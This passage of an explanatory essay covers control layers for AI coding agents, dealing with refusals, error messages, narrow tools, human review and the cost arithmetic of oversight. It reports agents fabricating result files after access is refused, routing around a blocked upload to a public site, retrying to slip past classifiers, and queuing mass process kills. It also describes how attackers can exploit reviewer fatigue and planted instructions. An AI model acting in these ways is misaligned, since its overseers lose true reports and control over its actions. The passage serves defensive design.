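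The third condition is whether the agent has another way to do the task. If it doesn't, refusing the action means that a person must do the work or it stays undone. Refusal can still be right for a command that might erase the customer database, but the company should recognise that it has chosen this outcome.

### What the agent should receive

After a refusal, the harness must return an explicit error to the agent. Vercel's *Completing the Toolbox*, a lesson on building a coding agent, shows what can happen otherwise. When the agent calls a tool that the developer has set to require approval, Vercel's software kit ends the run and hands the developer's program an approval request. The command can run only after the program calls the agent again with an approval. If the program only prints the agent's text, nobody sees the request, and the user may read "Sure, I'll delete those files now"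 and believe that the command ran. Vercel's sample code avoids this by returning a message that names the blocked command, and the agent can pass that message on to the user.

Returning an empty result is also risky. If the control layer refused a search for idle test accounts by returning an empty list, the agent could report that there were none. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents treated empty results as data, and an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing results for one class of tools.

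Even an explicit error may not be enough. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave a coding agent six tasks that involved fetching data and writing a result file. In one version of each task, the data service refused access. The agent ran on two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B:

| Outcome when access was refused | Original error, 8B | Original error, 32B | Error with added note, both models |
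|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Agent wrote an invented result file | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |

The note said that retrying or changing the arguments would not help, and it instructed the agent to tell the user what had happened. Each percentage in the columns for the original error comes from only six runs, and stronger models may need less help. The refusal also came from a data service rather than a control layer, although the agent's situation is much the same with either.

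The harness should keep the refused call in the conversation when it adds such a note. In another test by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors that it couldn't fix, such as denied permissions. The rate fell to 2% when the harness removed the failed call and added the note to the user's request. When the harness kept the call and put the same note after it, the model stopped every time.

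#### Naming a permitted alternative

An error message is more useful if it includes what the agent may do instead. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that included the violated rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Across five small and medium-sized models on customer service tasks, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with the fuller message. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

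*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a smaller test of 70 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. After a denial, agents completed the user's task 50% of the time when they received a reason, 32.5% when they received only "Tool call denied", and 34.9% when they received nothing. Giving a reason seems to have helped more than only saying that the call was denied.

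A control layer that refuses a call can sometimes find an allowed alternative itself. For 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, Sankar and colleagues' software found a similar call that the policy allowed, usually within milliseconds. In one case, the agent had tried to pay a bill that wasn't yet due, and the software proposed paying the customer's overdue bill instead. The researchers ran this search after the experiment, so they don't know how agents would have used the suggestions.

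Giving reasons for a refusal may weaken security. *KAIJU* (2026) warns that an agent can learn the policy's limits from a detailed refusal, then rephrase the command or try another tool. Its design returns only a generic failure. In the test by Ma and colleagues, no attack succeeded when agents received reasons, but the planted instructions were fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover attacks that adapt to refusals. A reasonable compromise is to name the permitted tool, as in "Use `delete_test_accounts`", without explaining which pattern triggered the block. The tool's name doesn't help an agent disguise a shell command.

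The agent should also disclose any change of method. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to stop, counts it as a failure if an agent works around a broken tool and presents the result as complete.

#### Repeated refusals

If an agent keeps running into refusals, a person should find out. Claude Code pauses auto mode after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

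They can also mean that the agent is trying one variation after another, which gives an imperfect check several chances to fail. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of three attempts is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure may be lower, because similar commands probably lead to similar errors. Still, a low miss rate per call gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying.

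The safeguard has a gap in non-interactive runs that have no way to ask for approval. In these runs, Claude Code blocks the action at the threshold but lets the agent continue, so a company that runs agents overnight would need to set up its own alert.

### Refusing the effect instead of the command

A refusal tied to one command can fail because the agent may get the same effect through another tool. This doesn't require hostile intent, since trying another method after an error is part of what makes an agent useful. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude Code in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about the internal drive would not have prevented this, but auto mode blocked the second attempt because of where the data was going.

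Vercel warns of the same weakness in its sample filter, which checks how a command begins. Claude Code's protection for critical folders covers two deletion commands. Anthropic notes that other approved commands can delete the same folders, so it recommends a sandbox as well.

The refusal should therefore apply to the effect or the resource. In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues described the effects of 199 tools, such as reading a record or placing a trade, and required explicit permission for each effect, so two tools that place trades need the same permission. Someone must review every description, and the method doesn't work for a general shell because nobody can list its effects in advance. LeanGuard refuses such tools, and calls to them made up 13% of those it stopped during simulated attacks.

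For a database, the simplest approach is still to give the agent's shell no login that can change customer accounts.

### Lost work and switched-off protection

Refusals also stop legitimate work, especially when that work needs the forbidden effect. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user's own request was malicious, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy stopped most of the harmless work in several fields, but in telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75% while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

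Users who can't get their work done may switch the protection off, and then they lose the useful refusals too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Frequent approval prompts are a more likely cause than refusals, because when Anthropic published the figure, auto mode wasn't yet the default and the standard mode asked for approval far more often than it refused anything. Anthropic also reports that fatigue from prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks.

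Some users also have a good reason to bypass checks. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's machine. The 25% includes both isolated and unprotected sessions. It also counts sessions rather than people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. To show that refusals lead people to turn the checks off, Anthropic would have to compare similar users who met different numbers of refusals, or at least ask users why they did it.

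A company can limit the damage by putting its most important refusals where users can't easily remove them. Claude Code's deny rules still apply when a user bypasses permission checks, although a user-installed extension can approve some of the denied calls. Administrators can also disable the bypass mode. A restriction on the database login is stronger because it doesn't depend on Claude Code's settings.

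### Refusing the clean-up script

In the account clean-up, `python cleanup.py` meets the conditions for refusal. It could delete customers' accounts, a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell whether it will, and the agent can use `delete_test_accounts` instead. The control layer could return this error:

```text
REFUSED: python cleanup.py did not run. It changed no accounts.
Reason: its effect on the customer database is unknown.
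Permitted: delete_test_accounts(inactive_days, max_count)
If that tool does not fit the task, stop and ask the user.
Do not report the clean-up as complete.
```

The company should also make sure the shell has no login for the customer database. Otherwise the agent could copy the script's query into a new file and run it.

The agent can now call `delete_test_accounts(90, 60)`, which goes to a person for approval. If nobody is available, the control layer refuses this call as well, and the agent should report that the accounts are still there. The delay does the company little harm, since nobody has used these accounts for 90 days. If the company hasn't built the narrow tool yet, the control layer can only return an error with an instruction to ask an employee, who will have to read the script or delete the accounts by hand.

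## Choosing between narrowing, review and refusal

The choice between narrowing, review and refusal depends on how much each kind of mistake costs and how often it happens. For example, refusing to delete idle test accounts costs the company little, but refusing an urgent repair could cost it a day's sales. A short calculation shows which of these costs and frequencies matter most.

### The expected cost of one call

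Take a stream of calls whose effects the control layer can't determine, such as scripts that an agent wants to run on a customer database. Five quantities describe it:

- p, the chance that a call is dangerous
- L, the loss if a dangerous call runs
- d, the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous calls that the reviewer stops
- c, the cost of a review
- V, the value of a harmless call

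If the reviewer never stops a harmless call, the average costs per call are:

- allow: pL
- review: c + p(1 − d)L
- refuse: (1 − p)V

Review is cheaper than allowing the call when c + p(1 − d)L < pL. This simplifies to c < dpL, so the review has to cost less than the loss it prevents on average. The reviewer's catch rate must therefore satisfy:

d > c/(pL)

Suppose that 1 call in 500 is dangerous (p = 0.002), a dangerous call costs $5,000, a review costs $1 and a harmless call is worth $20. These values are invented, and a company would have to substitute its own. Allowing every call then costs $10.00 per call, refusing every call costs $19.96, and the break-even catch rate is 10%. The cost of review depends on who does it. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers:

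| Reviewer | Catch rate | Loss prevented per call | Total cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | $10.50 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 | $9.64 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $1.70 | $9.30 |
| Reviewer as good as the classifier | 89% | $8.90 | $2.10 |

The average tester saves the company 36 cents per call. A tired tester prevents only 50 cents of loss for each dollar spent on review, so the company would do better to let the calls run without review.

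Even the 36-cent saving may be too optimistic, because real reviewers also stop harmless calls. If f is the false alarm rate, review costs a further (1 − p)fV. A tester who wrongly stopped 2% of harmless calls would add about 40 cents to the cost, more than the saving. Participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues wrongly stopped a larger share.

An automated reviewer breaks even at a much lower catch rate. That rate is about 1% if the reviewer costs one cent per call and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless calls, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's first test. An automated reviewer is therefore usually worth running, even on hidden effects it mostly misses.

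The same formula gives the value of showing reviewers a call's effects, which is the resulting increase in the catch rate times pL. In Hossain and colleagues' study, explaining an action's consequences raised volunteers' catch rate by 30.8 percentage points. In this example, an increase of that size would save $3.08 per call, so staging each script would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

### When nobody knows how dangerous the calls are

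A company can estimate c and V fairly well, but it rarely knows p. Review is the cheapest of the three options only when p lies within this range:

c/(dL) < p < (V − c)/(V + (1 − d)L)

Below the range, allowing the call is cheaper, and above it, refusing is cheaper. With the same values for L, c and V, the range depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Catch rate | Range of p in which review is cheapest |
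|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 13.6% | 0.15% to 0.44% |
| 89% | 0.02% to 3.3% |

The company would need to know p to within a factor of about three to justify using the average tester, but a rough guess is enough to justify a reviewer who catches 89%. Review can't be the best option at any p unless the catch rate d exceeds c/V + c/L, which is 5.02% here, so a reviewer who catches 5% is never the best choice.

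Comparisons like this go back to a rule Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition systems. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for a classifier, which should decline to answer when its expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. In the notation above, this means sending a call to review when pL ≥ c, which is the break-even formula for a perfect reviewer.

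Chow's rule assumes known probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a fixed limit. A company could similarly set a daily number of reviews and use them for the tool calls that seem most dangerous.

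Learning p from experience is also hard. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the question. If a few early reviews go well, the system may stop sending that kind of question to experts, and the model's frequent errors on it will go undetected. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it keeps sending questions for review until it has enough evidence.

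The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations with maths and medical questions. They measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. On the medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all its answers agreed. A method that treated these scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their algorithm. Designers of a control layer should be equally wary of using an agent's confidence in a script as an estimate of p.

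Actions give somewhat more feedback than answers, since someone may notice a missing database. But people often don't notice a leaked password or a few wrongly deleted accounts. A company could estimate p without relying on what people happened to notice by investigating a small random sample of the calls it allowed.

### Adding a wrapper

Now suppose the company builds a wrapper that covers 90% of the calls and removes 95% of their danger. Building and running it costs $1 per call, averaged over all calls. The company can send the remaining 10% to the average tester or refuse them:

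- review the rest: $1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × $10 + 0.1 × $9.64 ≈ $2.41
- refuse the rest: $1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × $10 + 0.1 × $19.96 ≈ $3.45

With a wrapper, review and refusal both cost far less than any option without one, except a reviewer who catches 89%. Most of the improvement comes from the wrapper, and the choice between review and refusal changes the total by only about a dollar.

This assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the calls, which is unlikely. Developers write wrappers for operations they understand, so the calls left over may be the riskiest. In the extreme case, all the danger is in the uncovered 10%. The chance that one of those calls is dangerous is then 2%, and its expected loss is $100:

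- review the rest: $1 + 0.1 × ($1 + 0.864 × $100) ≈ $9.74
- refuse the rest: $1 + 0.1 × 0.98 × $20 ≈ $2.96

Refusal is now a much better choice. It becomes the better choice when the uncovered tenth of the calls contains about 22% of the danger, so those calls need to be only slightly more than twice as risky as the average. In the extreme case, review would be better again only with a catch rate above 81%.

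A wrapper also has to be used often enough to recover its cost. The $1 per call assumed above is for a wrapper that costs $2,000 to build and handles 2,000 calls. If the danger is spread evenly, the wrapper saves about $8.23 per call, before its own cost, compared with having the average tester review everything. It therefore breaks even after about 243 calls.

The calculation also leaves out the useful work that a wrapper blocks. Such blocking may explain part of the 18-point fall in fulfilled tasks that Millstone and colleagues measured. If each blocked harmless call costs $20, every 1% of harmless calls blocked adds about 20 cents to the average cost per call.

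The simulation by Sigdel and Baral gives some support for starting with narrower operations. Argument checks and budgets accounted for most of the improvement in safety, while the gain from adding approvals and redaction could have been due to chance. They recommend introducing these checks and budgets first and keeping approvals for high-risk operations.

### Reviewers who have a queue

So far, c has been the cost of the reviewer's time. When several agents share a reviewer, each request also delays the others. In a model by Saketos and colleagues, sending a question to an expert is worthwhile only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the future cost of the added congestion. As the queue grows, the system accepts answers that it would have sent to an expert at a quieter time.

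Their model gives a simple formula for a queue that no new requests join. If each waiting request costs h per minute and the reviewer finishes one in any given minute with probability μ, clearing b requests costs:

D(b) = h · b(b + 1)/(2μ)

Adding one more request to the queue therefore costs D(b + 1) − D(b) = h(b + 1)/μ. Suppose a review takes two minutes on average (μ = 0.5) and a waiting agent costs 2 cents per minute. The extra request then costs 4(b + 1) cents. With eight requests already waiting, that is 36 cents, which cancels the average tester's saving. The cost is higher if more requests arrive later, because they have to wait too.

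Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar conclusion about social media posts. Platforms often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to send to human moderators. This creates long delays when many borderline posts arrive at once, and leaves moderators underused at quieter times. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to a moderator only if the loss that a review could avoid exceeds the delay it would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts waiting. They also keep one place in the queue for a post whose review would improve later decisions. With several reviewers, a system must also choose who gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a method for doing this within limits on the reviewers' workload, and tests it on fraud detection.

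The systems of Saketos and colleagues and of Lykouris and Weng rely on the machine's decision when the queue is too long. A control layer for an agent can also refuse the call. In the example, refusing a call that can't be reviewed has a lower expected loss than allowing it once p exceeds V/(V + L), or about 0.4%. The layer therefore needs a rule for when the reviewer is busy, and that rule may differ by type of call.

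### Reviewers who tire

Both queueing models assume that the human reviewer is always right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead models reviewers who get worse as they work. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Fatigue can therefore increase false alarms as well as misses.

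Mou and colleagues' system uses a reviewer's recent right and wrong decisions to determine whether to send them the next case. This is hard to do at a permission prompt, because the company seldom finds out whether an approval was right. The company could occasionally insert a dangerous-looking request that can't run, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, and stop relying on reviewers who approve it.

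*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how many cases the person has handled. In its simulation, a reviewer's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, then declines, and recovers before the next session. Each case sent to the reviewer adds to their fatigue, so the system has to account for harder cases that may come later. On four sets of images, the system was more accurate than methods that assume the reviewer's accuracy is constant, at every level of human involvement tested. But the reviewers were simulated, and their accuracy followed the kind of curve the system was designed for.

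Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to agents, using 125 hand-labelled actions, many of them deliberately difficult. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. Actions that the reviewer doesn't receive run automatically:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is reviewed |
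|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, reviewing every call let through more dangerous actions than reviewing about two thirds of them. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and confirming it would take a study of real reviewers. The percentages are high because the test set is difficult. Even so, the simulation shows why a company can't treat d as fixed when deciding how many calls to send for review.

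### Attackers and rare disasters

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, when the control layer sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but the success rate rose to around 80% by about 250. A more selective control layer only delays this attack, so it also needs a limit on requests per session, after which it refuses further requests.

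Attackers also change p, because they can choose the calls that reviewers are worst at judging or work through whatever a wrapper doesn't cover. When an agent reads web pages or emails from strangers, it is therefore reasonable to plan for the case in which all the danger is in the uncovered 10%.

Expected costs also hide rare disasters. An average loss of $5,000 could mean that every dangerous call costs $5,000, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs $5 million. The formulas give the same result for both, but a small company might not survive the $5 million loss. Anthropic describes an agent in a long session that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A company should set the maximum loss it can bear and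 restrict the agent's access so that no single call can exceed it, whatever the average cost.

### A decision procedure

These results suggest an order in which to consider the options:

1. Remove any access that the task doesn't need, starting with access that could cause a loss the company can't bear.
2. If the agent needs an operation often, build a narrow tool for it and cap how much each call can change.
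3. If a call falls outside the narrow tools but someone can fully undo it, let it run and check the result afterwards.
4. If nobody can undo the call, hold it for review, provided that a suitable reviewer can see its effects and has time to examine them.
5. Refuse everything else, and record what the agent was trying to do.

The question of how often an operation is used comes early because a company can spread the cost of a good wrapper over many calls, and reviewers then have more time for the calls it doesn't cover. The records from the fifth step show which wrapper to build next. If agents are repeatedly refused the same operation, it may be common enough to justify a wrapper.

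The third step relies on what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls post-execution review, in which the agent acts and someone inspects the results before it commits them or continues. If restoring a backup costs $50, the expected loss in the example falls from $10 to 10 cents, and even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth $1 per call. These savings depend on someone noticing the damage. If one dangerous call in ten goes unnoticed and still costs $5,000, the expected loss rises to $1.09. This step is never suitable for calls that send data out, because restoring a backup can't retrieve the data.

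#### A frequent database clean-up

Suppose the company wants to delete idle test accounts every night. A $2,000 wrapper breaks even after 243 calls, which takes about eight months at one call a night. The company should therefore build `delete_test_accounts` and refuse `python cleanup.py`.

Asking a person to approve each deletion makes sense while the tool is new. After that, if the wrapper removes 95% of the danger, the expected loss is 50 cents per call, which is less than the $1 cost of a review. The expected loss is even lower because the company can restore deleted accounts within 30 days. The company can then let calls within the cap run without approval and involve a person only when more accounts match than the cap allows. The reviewer can investigate why so many accounts matched, for example by asking whether the sales team has changed how it uses the test marker.

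#### A rare production migration

A migration changes the structure of a database, for instance by moving customers' addresses into a separate table. A company might run one on its live database only a few times a year, and each is different, so a wrapper would rarely be worth building. A migration is also hard to undo, because restoring yesterday's backup would erase today's orders.

The migration therefore reaches the fourth step, and the company can afford a much more careful review than a permission prompt. Suppose that 2% of the agent's migrations are dangerous, a bad one costs $200,000, and refusing a good one costs $3,000 because an engineer must rewrite it by hand. Allowing the agent to proceed then costs $4,000 on average, and refusing costs $2,940. If an engineer spends $200 of time running the migration on a copy and checking the differences, review is the cheapest option as long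 as the engineer catches at least 32% of the dangerous migrations. At a 60% catch rate, review costs $1,800. If the engineer approves the command as casually as the average tester did, review costs $3,656, which is more than refusing.

The company should schedule the review for when the engineer is rested and has no other work waiting. If the migration can't run on a copy first, the engineer can't see its effects beforehand, and the agent shouldn't run it.

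#### An unknown binary

An agent that has to shrink some images might download a compiled program called `shrink` and ask to run it. The task may never come up again, so there is no reason to build a wrapper. The program could upload files, which nobody can undo, and a reviewer has no source code to read, so the procedure ends in a refusal.

The arithmetic supports this even though p is unknown. With the original values, allowing the program is cheaper than refusing it only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 250. If the agent's machine holds credentials whose theft would cost $1 million, the chance would have to be below 1 in 50,000, which nobody can establish for an unfamiliar download.

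The refusal applies to running the program with the agent's normal access. The harness could instead offer a sandbox that contains only copies of the images and has no network connection or credentials. The program could then damage only the copies, and a person could look at the resulting images before using them. If the program doesn't work without a network connection, the refusal should stand, and the agent can look for an image tool that the company already uses.
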